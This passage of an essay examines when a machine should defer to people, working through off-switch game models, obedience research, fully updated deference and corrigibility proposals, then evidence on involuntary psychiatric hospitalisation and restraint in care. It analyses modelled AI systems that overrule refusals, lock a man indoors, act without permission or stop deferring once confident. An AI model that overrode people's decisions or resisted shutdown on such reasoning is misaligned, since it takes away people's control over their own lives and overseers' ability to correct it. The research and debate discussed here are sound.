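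Real people sometimes stop an action that would have helped them, or allow one that harms them. An invented example shows how such errors affect the robot's choice. Suppose that the system is considering keeping the older man indoors for the day. It calculates a probability of 0.6 that this would be good for him, worth +10, and a probability of 0.4 that it would be bad for him, worth −20, perhaps because he would miss a friend's funeral. If the system lets him decide, he makes the wrong choice at rate e, whichever of the two is true. The expected payoffs are

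keeping him in: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

doing nothing: 0

deferring: 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

Deferring is best while e is below 3/7, or about 43%, so the system would defer to a man whose judgment was only slightly better than a coin toss. If his judgment were worse than that, the system would do nothing, and he would go out anyway.

Now suppose that the system is 95% sure that staying in would be good for him. Keeping him in is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so deferring is best only while e is below about 9.5%. If he errs more often than that, the system locks the door. The limit keeps falling as the system becomes more confident:

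| Probability that staying in is good for him | Keeping him in | Deferring | Defers while e is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% | Does nothing |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% | Locks the door |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% | Locks the door |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% | Locks the door |

The more confident a machine is in its decision, the less human error it takes to justify overruling a person, because the person's answer is less likely to improve the outcome. If the machine is 95% confident that its decision is right, a person's refusal can prevent a bad outcome in only one case in 20 and would be a mistake in the other 19.

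Whether the system should overrule someone depends as much on the harm a mistake would do as on how confident the system is. If the harm of wrongly keeping him in were set at 200 instead of 20, a system that was 95% sure would defer to him until his error rate reached about 49%. Whoever sets the value for wrongful confinement therefore has a large influence on how often the system defers.

Neth found a similar effect in the hotel example. Suppose Rob is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel, because its value to her lies somewhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. That advantage is so small that Rob does better to book without asking if her answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. Her answers could be wrong even if she isn't foolish, because Rob might mishear her, or she might lie to him or to herself about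 what she wants.

The machine has to estimate e, which requires distinguishing a person's errors from his values. If it treats each refusal as a sign of poor judgement, its estimate of e will rise every time he says no. The same calculation applies when someone else decides for him. In the review of surrogates' predictions, relatives were wrong about patients' wishes 32% of the time. In the invented example, a machine that was 60% sure would still defer to someone with that error rate, but one that was 95% sure would not.

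Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more detailed model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the human allows the action is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how irrational she is. If β is 5, she wrongly refuses an action worth +10 about 12% of the time, but wrongly allows one worth −20 only about 2% of the time. When the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

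Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human contradicts the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's answers depend strongly on what is good for her. The second term is what the robot would lose if she contradicted it at random.

This model underestimates human error, because people make some of their worst mistakes when the stakes are high. A frightened patient may refuse an operation that would save his life. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that people may decide badly because their preferences are inconsistent or because they cannot process the data in time, as when stocks are traded in milliseconds.

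Sometimes a machine clearly should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch. They add that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because what matters is the passenger's ability to reason. Similarly, an older man's unsteady legs make him more likely to fall, but they aren't evidence that he makes bad decisions.

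Designers could try to solve the problem by making a machine extremely uncertain about its own judgment. But in simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less helpful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. A system that asked the man's permission before every reminder would soon annoy him, and he might unplug it.

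### Obedient machines and inferring machines

In the off-switch game, a person can only allow or stop one action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them wrong. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers from the orders what the person wants and then does whatever seems best.

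The value of an action to a person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight the person gives it. Only the person knows the weights, but each order gives the robot evidence about them. For example, if a man has asked for soft-boiled eggs 40 times and one morning presses the button for hard-boiled, he has probably pressed the wrong button. A robot that always obeys will boil the egg hard, while one that infers what he wants from all his orders may not.

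Milli and colleagues prove that the best inferring robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one, because it can always follow an order and disobeys only when it expects to do better. The two robots do equally well only if the person is perfectly rational, in which case the best robot obeys every order. As the inferring robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows an order only when the order is the best choice. The more irrational the person, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because the orders contain more mistakes.

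The proof in favour of a robot that overrules people assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot a list of features that was too short or too long. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than if it had followed every order. When irrelevant features were added, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but still did better than a robot that followed every order.

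A missing feature can make a sensible order look like a mistake. Suppose that a care system considers only warmth and safety, and scores three ways for the man to spend the morning:

| Plan | Warmth | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the shops | −1 | −1 |
| Sit on the porch | 0 | 0 |
| Stay indoors | 1 | 1 |

A man chooses to spend the morning on his porch rather than stay indoors or walk to the shops. An AI system scores the three options on warmth and safety. If the weights on these add up to more than zero, staying indoors scores highest, and if they add up to less than zero, walking to the shops does. No weights make the porch better than both alternatives, so the system can only classify his choice as a mistake. He chose the porch because he wants to talk to a neighbour who passes at ten, and the system doesn't include company in its scores.

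Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows how a powerful machine can drive down whatever its objective leaves out. In the simulations, the same omission could also lead the machine to disregard the person's objections. The simulated people had randomly chosen values, so the results don't show how often this would happen in a real home, but an error that makes the machine disregard objections is a strong reason for caution.

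Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often its own method would have led it to follow each order if that order were the first it had received. If the list is complete, the method should nearly always have led it to obey. If the method would have disobeyed more often than that, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than an ordinary inferring robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

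### A machine sure of its own benevolence

A machine that aims only to benefit a person may still overrule her. The robot in the off-switch game has no other goal, and it defers only because it is unsure what would benefit her. If the system in the invented example were certain that staying in was good for the man, keeping him in would be worth 10 and deferring would be worth 10 × (1 − e), where e is his chance of deciding wrongly. It would therefore lock the door if e were above zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's interests defers only if she is perfectly rational, which no real person is.

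Making such a machine care more about the man would not change its decision. If it valued his welfare twice as much, every payoff would double, and locking the door would still have the highest payoff. Williamson's humanoids are similar, since they never doubt that they know what is good for people.

A machine can be right that it means well and still be wrong about what someone wants, so it needs to remain uncertain about what they want even if it is sure of its own intentions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, if people are only partly rational, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't enough, however, because the system that was 95% sure still locked the door when the man's error rate was above 9.5%.

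Neth's main objection is that a good prior, the set of probabilities the machine starts with, will probably be as hard to specify as a good objective. The off-switch game was appealing partly because designers would not need to specify people's values exactly, since a machine that was wrong about them would let itself be stopped. But once people can send misleading signals, whether the machine lets itself be stopped depends on its prior. Overruling a mistaken refusal can look reasonable to an outsider if the prior is sensible, but it can look terrible if the prior is strange.

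A machine may also ask people what they want without deferring to their answers. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, Rob expects slightly less than 40 if he does whatever she says, and exactly 40 if he hears her answer and books the hotel regardless. Similarly, a care system could ask the man every morning whether he wanted to go out, then lock the door whatever he replied. Asking makes the system look respectful, but it protects him only if his answer can change what the system does.

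Some machines might not consult a person at all. Neth notes that an agent designed to give extra weight to the worst possible outcome can have reason to refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. Designers could want that kind of caution for other purposes, but it might weaken the machine's incentive to defer to people.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that giving an AI the goal of human welfare does not by itself protect people's power to overrule it.

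### A machine that has finished learning

The invented table can also describe one system over time. Suppose a system is 60% sure at first that staying in on icy days is good for the man, and 99% sure after observing him for a year. The error rate it tolerates from him falls from 43% to 2%. It now gives his refusal much less weight, though he may reason as well as he did a year ago.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a site that explained AI alignment, turns this into a general objection. A machine defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't, so once it has learned everything it can from them, it no longer has that reason to defer. Any remaining doubt doesn't give it a reason to defer either, because it chooses whatever is best on average across the possibilities. The objection also applies earlier, since a machine that expects to learn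 enough later has a reason to avoid being stopped now.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) uses an analogy to explain the original hope that a machine unsure of its goals would accept correction. An owner tells a machine to do whatever is written in an envelope locked in a safe-deposit box. The machine has to guess the contents, so it stops when the owner says it has guessed wrong. The objection is that the machine could question the owner until it was satisfied that it knew the contents, and then stop listening.

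One possible way to keep an AI system deferring to people is to prevent it from learning what they want. As Arbital points out, this also removes the reason to defer, because a person's refusal is evidence of what is good for them only if the system can learn from their behaviour. But a system that can learn from their behaviour can eventually learn enough to stop needing to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had recognised part of the problem. In their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the off switch. They acknowledged that if the robot had other sources of information, it might gain by avoiding shutdown until it had learned more.

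None of this would do the man much harm if the system always reached the right answer. If it had correctly learned that he would rather risk the ice, it would leave the door unlocked. The danger is that it will become confident in a wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes this a serious possibility, because a mistaken assumption about which of his choices are errors can persist no matter how much the system observes him.

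Astral Codex Ten reports a debate about the objection between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell argued that a method for learning values is much easier to get right than the values themselves. He compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, which nobody can guess but an algorithm can calculate. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule would be far simpler than a full description of human values. But he replied that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the machine is no easier to switch off for having learned them from people. Russell maintained that the machine would still let itself be switched off in the end, for the reasons given in the original paper.

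Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for a system that eventually becomes certain, while Russell's reply is more convincing for one that always has more to learn. People's wishes change, so a system that allowed for this might never finish learning about the man. It would still need enough doubt for his answer to affect its decision. With the payoffs in the example, if he errs 5% of the time, the system must see at least a 2.6% chance that staying in is not good for him. Below that level, it would lock the door despite his objection.

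It is also unclear how to give a modern AI system this kind of doubt. Neth observes that current systems have no obvious counterpart to the rules these models assume, such as maximising expected utility. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about systems trained by deep learning, the method behind LLMs. Russell agreed, but said future systems might combine deep learning with directly programmed parts. The off-switch game is therefore better evidence about what designers should aim for than about what an existing chatbot would do.

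### When the person knows less than the machine

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, but people often consult a machine because it knows more than they do. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each player sees only part of the situation. They found that the robot may do better by acting without waiting for the human's decision, even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

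Their example is a person who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the program it would use is an old type or a new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
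| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the program is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. Refusing gives 0, so their overall average is 1. They do better if the assistant runs the old program without asking and waits only when it has the new one. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. An assistant that chooses the best policy for her will therefore sometimes act without permission.

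Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything the other does, that player can make every decision without lowering the expected payoff. The older man and his care system each have information the other lacks. The system's sensors may show that he has been unsteady all week, while he knows why he wants to go out.

Telling the person more can make the machine defer less. In a variant of the example, the operating system has three possible versions. When the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to wait with either type of program. When she can see the whole number, it does best to wait with one type and run the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra knowledge lets them avoid the worst combination of program and operating system and run the program in all the others, but only if the assistant sometimes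 acts without asking her.

Communication can also support either deferring to the person or overruling her. If the machine can tell her everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to her without making the outcome worse. If she can tell the machine everything she has observed, it never needs to defer. In this model, a man who explained his life to a care system would be giving it the information it needed to decide without him.

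The person would still get the best average payoff, which is the reason to accept such an arrangement if the payoff includes everything they care about. Garber and colleagues warn that it may not. It could, for example, leave out the person's wish to make the decision themselves, as Armstrong and Mindermann's model did. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking has no drawbacks, that the players meet only once and that the person is rational. They don't know how often their surprising cases would occur in practice.

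Other researchers have tried to make machines accept correction without relying as much on the machines' doubts about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result works only for a machine that is already trying to serve a human's interests, and that nobody has worked out how to build one. It proposes a way to change any goal so that a machine pursuing it would accept updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that a small set of objectives can guarantee that a machine accepts correction in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game.

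*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps a role for uncertainty, but also requires a machine's preferences about being shut down to be independent of its other preferences. In a care system that met this requirement, the number of falls it expected to prevent would not affect whether it obeyed an order to stop. Its designers would still have to decide whose orders count. The man might tell it to unlock the door while his son, who pays for the system, tells it to keep the door locked.

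## Whether confining people protects them

The invented examples of a locked front door included a figure for how much the older man would benefit from staying in. In real life, somebody has to find out whether confinement makes people safer. It can keep a person away from danger for a few days, but it can also make him lose his job, his home or his trust in doctors. Some of the best evidence comes from psychiatric hospitals, where doctors confine people who seem likely to harm themselves or others.

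### Involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County

Doctors in the United States hospitalise people against their will about 1.2 million times a year. It is hard to tell whether this helps, because doctors try to choose the people most at risk. If those people later die more often than the people who went home, the hospital may have harmed them, or they may have been in more danger from the start.

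Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy avoided this problem in *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They used records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. In a typical case there, a relative or friend calls a hotline, and the police take the person to an emergency department. A doctor has two hours to decide whether mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others. If so, the hospital can hold them for up to five days, and a court can extend the stay. The study covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 between June 2014 and the end of 2023. Doctors hospitalised 78% of these people.

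A doctor near the lenient end of the range hospitalised 64% of patients, while one near the strict end hospitalised 93%. Patients have little influence over which doctor they see, because whoever is free takes the most urgent case on the list. Within a given shift, whether a patient gets a strict or a lenient doctor is therefore largely a matter of chance, as with the New York bail judges. Economists call this quasi-random assignment.

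Invented figures show how this helps. Suppose that a strict doctor and a lenient doctor work the same shifts and see 1,000 patients each. The strict doctor hospitalises 900 and the lenient one 700. Over the next three months, 45 of the strict doctor's patients and 40 of the lenient doctor's face a charge for a violent crime. The two groups were alike when they arrived, so the 200 extra hospitalisations probably caused the five extra charges:

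effect = difference in charges / difference in hospitalisations = (4.5% − 4.0%) / (90% − 70%) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. This figure applies only to the 200 patients about whom the doctors would disagree. It reveals nothing about the 700 whom both would hospitalise.

Emanuel and colleagues estimate that about 43% of the people evaluated were judgement calls, like those 200 patients. Nobody can tell which individuals they were, because only one doctor evaluated each person.

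For these people, hospitalisation increased the harms it is supposed to prevent. It raised the share charged with a violent crime within three months from 3.3% to 5.9%, and the share who died by suicide or overdose from 1.1% to 2.1%. Emanuel and colleagues found no significant difference in either outcome when they simply compared everyone hospitalised with everyone released.

Other records suggest that hospitalisation might do harm by disrupting people's work and housing. It reduced people's earnings in the following quarter by $1,128, or 19% of what those with jobs had earned in the quarter before. Many employers treat several days of unexplained absence as quitting. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the month after the evaluation. Some families may not want to live with someone a doctor has officially declared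 dangerous. Earlier research links job loss to suicide, but Emanuel and colleagues could not show directly that lost jobs or homes led to the deaths.

They found less support for an explanation based on drug tolerance. A few days without drugs can lower a person's tolerance enough for their usual dose to kill them. If this were the main cause, most of the extra deaths should come soon after release, but the effect grew over several months. The effect was also significant among people with no diagnosed drug problem. Hospitalisation didn't lead more people to attend outpatient care or fill their prescriptions, so it doesn't seem to have brought lasting treatment that could offset the disruption. They could not tell from the records whether medical debt, broken routines or the distress of other patients played a part.

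### Objections to the study

Freddie deBoer, a writer and former psychiatric inpatient, demanded a retraction in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. He pointed out that about 48% of the people whom doctors hospitalised had a serious mental illness, against 29% of those they released, so the hospitalised group might have done worse anyway. This objection would be decisive against a simple comparison of the two groups, but the study compares all of the strict doctors' patients with all of the lenient doctors' patients, whether or not they went to hospital. Welle, who works for the county, made this reply in Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*.

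deBoer also doubts that chance decides who sees which doctor. Strict doctors might work at times when sicker people arrive, or a nurse might steer patients toward a favourite colleague. To deal with the first possibility, Emanuel and colleagues compared only patients who came to the same hospital in the same month and at the same time of day. They also checked whether strict doctors saw different kinds of patients. Traits such as age, sex and past arrests helped to predict who would go to hospital, but not how strict the doctor was. This makes a large imbalance unlikely, although the groups could still differ in something that the records omit, such as how severe a person's symptoms were that night.

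A harder problem is that doctors do more than decide on admission. A lenient doctor might also be better at calming people down and arranging help before they go home. Some of the benefit would then come from the doctor, but the method would attribute it to staying out of hospital. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test for this. They note that different doctors treat patients on the ward, which is a good answer for people who are admitted but not for those sent home.

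The method also assumes that strict doctors would generally hospitalise the same people as lenient doctors, plus some others. deBoer objects that one doctor may worry most about suicidal talk and another about aggression. Welle told Aftab that doctors who are strict with one group of patients, such as people who have attempted suicide, tend to be strict with others, such as people who have not.

Finally, the outcomes are rare. About 1% of the people in the study, roughly 170, died by suicide or overdose within three months. Welle replied that the results would not have been statistically significant if the sample had been too small. This is only partly reassuring, because when an outcome is rare, an estimate has to be large to reach significance, and large estimates are often too high. The evidence that hospitalisation did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it nearly doubled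 the risk. A reader of *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a summary on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, also complained that the study found no significant effect on crime as a whole. The researchers answered that they had focused on violent charges because the law is meant to prevent violence.

Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"*, warn against concluding that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good. Their findings cover one county with a high rate of hospitalisation. In 2012 a man whom doctors had previously hospitalised opened fire at a psychiatric hospital in Pittsburgh, which probably made doctors more cautious. Public Source, a local news outlet, reports that fear of liability often drives their decisions. Where doctors hospitalise fewer people, the patients whose cases are judgement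 calls would probably be sicker, and hospital might help them.

The psychiatrist Awais Aftab was sceptical of the study at first but came to find the data compelling. He advises doctors to admit patients only "if you're very sure this is what they need", according to Case Western Reserve University.

### The case for confinement

The study does not count against hospitalising people whom every doctor would hospitalise. Suppose a man has just tried to kill himself and says he will try again tonight. People often act on suicidal and violent impulses with very little planning, so a few days on a secure ward may keep him alive until the impulse passes. If he is psychotic, medication may restore his ability to decide for himself, and a soft paternalist could support confining him for that reason.

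*Ethical Issues in Clinical Decision-Making about Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment* (Laureano, Laranjeira and colleagues, 2024) reviews 35 articles, several of which defend involuntary treatment as a way of restoring autonomy. One article sets two conditions for overriding a patient's refusal: the patient must be unable to know what is in his own interest, and the people treating him must be able to know it. Doctors can often establish the first by examining him, but the Allegheny results give a reason to doubt the second when the case is a judgement call.

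Many patients later approve of their confinement. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2010), in *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, followed 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries. After three months, between 46% and 86% of those interviewed thought their admission had been right, depending on the country. deBoer credits his hospitalisation with saving his life. These judgements deserve weight because the patients know what confinement was like and what they were like beforehand. But they don't know how they would have fared at home, and a survey after three months can't include anyone who has died. The figures also imply that in some countries about half of those interviewed still thought their admission had been wrong.

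Defenders of confinement can also question whether the alternatives work. Geller, the medical director of a psychiatric hospital in Massachusetts, notes that the state doubled the capacity of its mobile crisis teams, but hospital admissions did not fall afterwards. Allegheny County is trying something similar. Behavioural health workers there now answer some emergency calls, according to *Statement from DHS*, the county's response to the study. If such services don't work for the people doctors now hospitalise, closing wards could leave those people without help.

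### Why rare harms are hard to target

An optimist might hope that a machine would pick out the few people who really need protection and leave everyone else alone. This is much harder than it sounds when the harm is rare. Suppose that a test predicts whether people will suffer some serious harm in the coming year. Its sensitivity is the share of future victims whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves unflagged. What matters most to a person whom the test has flagged is its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people to whom the harm would in fact happen:

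positive predictive value = true cases flagged / everyone flagged.

If the base rate is 0.1%, then 100 people in a population of 100,000 will suffer the harm. A test with 80% sensitivity flags 80 of them. The result then depends on the specificity:

| Specificity | True cases flagged | Other people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | 80 | about 100 | about 44% |

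With a specificity of 95%, a system would wrongly flag 5% of the 99,900 people who were not in danger, or about 5,000 people. If it confined everyone it flagged, it would confine about 62 people unnecessarily for each one who was in danger. Even with 99.9% specificity, more than half of the people it confined would have been safe at home.

Real suicide-prediction models are closer to the first row. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of 53 studies published up to April 2025, gives a sensitivity of 45% to 82% and a specificity of 91% to 95%. The positive predictive value was 6% to 17% in the groups studied, but the review estimates that it would be 0.1% in populations where these outcomes are rare.

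A simple rule connects these figures. If the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, then

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

In the better models, the last term is about 10, so a flag raises a 0.1% risk to about 1%. Among the judgement calls in Allegheny County, where 1.1% would have died within three months without hospitalisation, a flag would raise the risk to about 10%. About nine in ten of the people flagged would have survived those three months at home. In practice a flag could raise the risk by less, because people in crisis share many of the warning signs that distinguish them from the general population.

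A weaker test can have a much higher positive predictive value in a group at greater risk. *Machine learning strategies for predicting pediatric suicidal behaviors* tested models on children in a Brazilian emergency setting. The best model for suicide attempts had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of only 76%, yet 34% of the children it flagged were true cases. These figures imply that about 15% of all the children tested were true cases.

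More intelligent systems with better data may well make more specific predictions. But if people often act on an impulse that lasts minutes, whether someone dies in March depends partly on events that have not happened by January, such as a quarrel or a phone call from a friend. Even a forecaster with perfect records would have to guess at such events.

### Predicting danger and predicting benefit

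Even an accurate forecast of danger would not show whom to confine. The benefit of confining someone is

benefit = risk if left at liberty − risk if confined.

A risk model estimates only a person's risk without confinement, and the people at highest risk may not be the ones confinement would help. Suppose that Ann has a 10% risk of dying at home and a 12% risk if doctors hospitalise her, because she would lose the job that helps her cope. Ben has a 4% risk at home and a 1% risk in hospital. A system that ranked people by their risk at home would confine Ann before Ben, although hospital would raise her risk and lower his.

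The difference matters most when a system flags many people by mistake. If confinement protects half of the 80 people really in danger among the 5,075 flagged by the test with 95% specificity, it prevents 40 cases. If it also causes the same harm to 1% of the other 4,995, it creates about 50 new cases. With 99.9% specificity, it would create only about one. A better forecast can therefore turn a harmful policy into a useful one, if confinement helps the people correctly flagged. The 1% figure matches the increase in deaths among the Allegheny judgement calls, but it might be too high for people who are not in crisis.

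Once a doctor has hospitalised someone, nobody can observe what that person would have done at home. The same problem arises when judges detain defendants before trial. Emanuel and colleagues tried to find out whether the effect of hospitalisation varied with patients' predicted risk, but their results were too noisy to be useful.

Designers who lack records of who benefited may be tempted to train a system on doctors' decisions instead. Silva, Gholam and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting involuntary hospitalization in psychiatry*, applied machine learning to 25,584 psychiatric admissions in the Swiss canton of Vaud, 38% of them involuntary. Their simplest model used only three facts: how aggressive the patient was, who had referred him and his main diagnosis. If he was at least moderately aggressive and somebody else had referred him, his admission had a 68% chance of being involuntary,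 compared with 21% if he had referred himself.

The three models that Silva and colleagues compared had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on involuntary and on voluntary patients) of 68% to 72%. But even a model with 100% accuracy would copy any bias in the decisions of doctors in Vaud, as Kahneman's equations copy any bias in a clinician's. Vaud had the highest rate of involuntary admission in Switzerland, and Swiss law allows such admission when a person needs treatment that he can't otherwise get, even if he isn't dangerous. A hospital in Pennsylvania that used such a model would apply the habits of Vaud's doctors and the Swiss legal standard to its own patients. The data also exclude people whom doctors sent home, so the models could not learn how they fared. Silva and colleagues wanted to identify what leads to coercion so that hospitals could prevent it, and their models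 suit that purpose much better than deciding whom to confine.

### Language models and psychiatric admission

No study seems to have compared LLMs with psychiatrists on whether to hospitalise a patient. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with clinicians on assessing symptoms, but two doctors who agree about a patient's symptoms can still disagree about whether to admit him.

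*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) tested how steady the models' judgements are by having four LLMs score the hospitalisation risk of 50 invented patients. Each profile began with 15 relevant facts, such as age, diagnosis and a depression score. The researchers then added as many as 50 facts that should make almost no difference, such as eye colour, whether the patient liked chocolate and whether he recycled, and repeated the test with four versions of the prompt.

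As the number of irrelevant facts grew, GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from their starting values under every version of the prompt, Llama 3.3's under three versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's under two. The extra facts had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores, but telling it to reason logically shifted them considerably. The paper's abstract reports instability for all models and prompts, which goes further than these results.

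The patients were invented, so there were no outcomes to check the scores against, and no psychiatrists took part. The experiment is a good reason not to let these models decide on admission, but it doesn't show that they are less consistent than doctors. In Allegheny County, a patient's chance of going to hospital depended heavily on who was on duty.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 LLMs about 19 psychiatric cases. It used no answer key because experts often disagree about the right treatment. Each case came in three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative and the patient, and the models' recommendations differed between them. When asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, the models more often named options they had themselves rated inappropriate for the case, usually with conditions. None of the questions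 concerned admission, but if the same pattern held there, a son who asked whether any care home would suit his father might get a list of homes from a model that would not otherwise have suggested moving him.

### Restraint and tracking in the care of older people

The Allegheny study left out people aged 65 and over because relatives and specialists often share in decisions about them. For older people, some of the best evidence concerns physical restraint in nursing homes. Staff use belts, bed rails and chairs with fixed tables to stop residents from getting up and falling. But restraint can weaken residents' muscles, and they may hurt themselves trying to climb over a rail.

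Köpke, Mühlhauser and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of a Guideline-Based Multicomponent Intervention on Use of Physical Restraints in Nursing Homes*, ran a trial in 36 German homes. Half of the homes, chosen at random, received training and materials to help staff avoid restraints. After six months, 22.6% of residents in those homes were restrained, compared with 29.1% in the other homes. Rates of falls and of fractures from falls did not differ significantly between the two groups.

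This trial shows that homes can use fewer restraints without a large increase in injuries, which weakens the assumption that the most restrictive care is the safest. It doesn't prove that restraints are useless, because the training freed only six or seven residents in every 100 from them. Even if each of those residents became 20 percentage points more likely to fall, the fall rate for the whole home would rise by little more than one point, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

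Electronic tracking is milder than a belt or a locked ward. A man with dementia who carries a location device may be able to walk to the shops alone, because his daughter can find him if he gets lost. Staff could also use the same device to keep him in, by having it sound an alarm whenever he reached the garden gate. Its effect on his liberty depends on how people use it. Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living in dementia*, tested packages of technology in the homes of 495 people in England. Compared with basic equipment such as smoke detectors and pendant alarms, the fuller packages did not significantly delay people's moves into care over two years. The trial tested whole packages, so it can't show what tracking alone would do.

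Even if restraint reduced falls, that alone would not justify it. In 1972 the American writer Robert Perske used the phrase "dignity of risk" in an article about people with intellectual disabilities. He argued that taking risks is part of an ordinary life, and that carers who remove every risk also take away some of a person's dignity and chance to develop. Many people who work with older adults have since adopted the phrase. Perske's argument is a reason for care homes to record how often residents go out as well as how often they fall. The argument doesn't establish how much risk is too much, and it is weaker for a resident who no longer understands that the road outside is dangerous.

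### What a better judge would need to know

To decide well whether to confine someone, a human or machine would need to estimate how that person would fare under each option, including after release. That requires facts about his symptoms, his job, his home and the people around him. It also requires records of how similar people fared in and out of confinement, and these are scarce.

Morris and Kleinman (2022), in *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization*, call for governments to collect such data systematically. Silver, in *Measuring effectiveness of involuntary hospitalization*, lists the outcomes they suggest measuring, which include self-harm, violence, emergency visits and imprisonment. Welle told Aftab that even figures on how often involuntary hospitalisation happens are available for only 24 of the 50 states. Allegheny County's records are unusually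 good, but they don't include discharge dates. Welle hopes to repeat the study elsewhere, analyse the written petitions that start each case, and survey a representative group of former patients. The surveys could reveal harms and benefits missing from court and death records.

A randomised trial would give clearer answers, but Emanuel and colleagues consider it unethical to choose at random who goes to hospital. That objection is strong when a patient is in obvious danger, but weaker for judgement calls, where the decision already depends heavily on which doctor the patient happens to see. Two doctors could evaluate each patient separately, and those they disagreed about could be randomly assigned to a ward or to intensive support at home.

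Such a trial would need about 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in Allegheny County, between death rates of 2.1% and 1.1%. The county's sample contained about 750 judgement calls a year, so recruiting that many people would take more than six years even if everybody took part. Testing whether the effect differed by that much between two kinds of patient, such as those with and without jobs, would require about four times as many people. A more intelligent machine could analyse the results better, but it would still need a trial to produce them.

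Replacing doctors with a machine could make the evidence on hospitalisation worse. Emanuel and colleagues could measure its effect only because doctors disagreed about whom to hospitalise. A single consistent system would always make the same decision for similar patients, so nobody could compare those who were hospitalised with those who were not. Removing noise, which Kahneman counted as the machine's great advantage, would also remove the means of discovering that its policy was harmful. Designers could avoid this by having the system decide some of its closest cases at random and record the outcomes.

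If the older man agrees, his family can run a small test by having him spend a month in a care home. They can see whether he eats properly, sleeps well and still sees his friends there, though a month is too short to tell whether he falls less often. At the end, he can tell them whether he wants to stay.

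## What AI systems now do when safety and a user's wishes conflict

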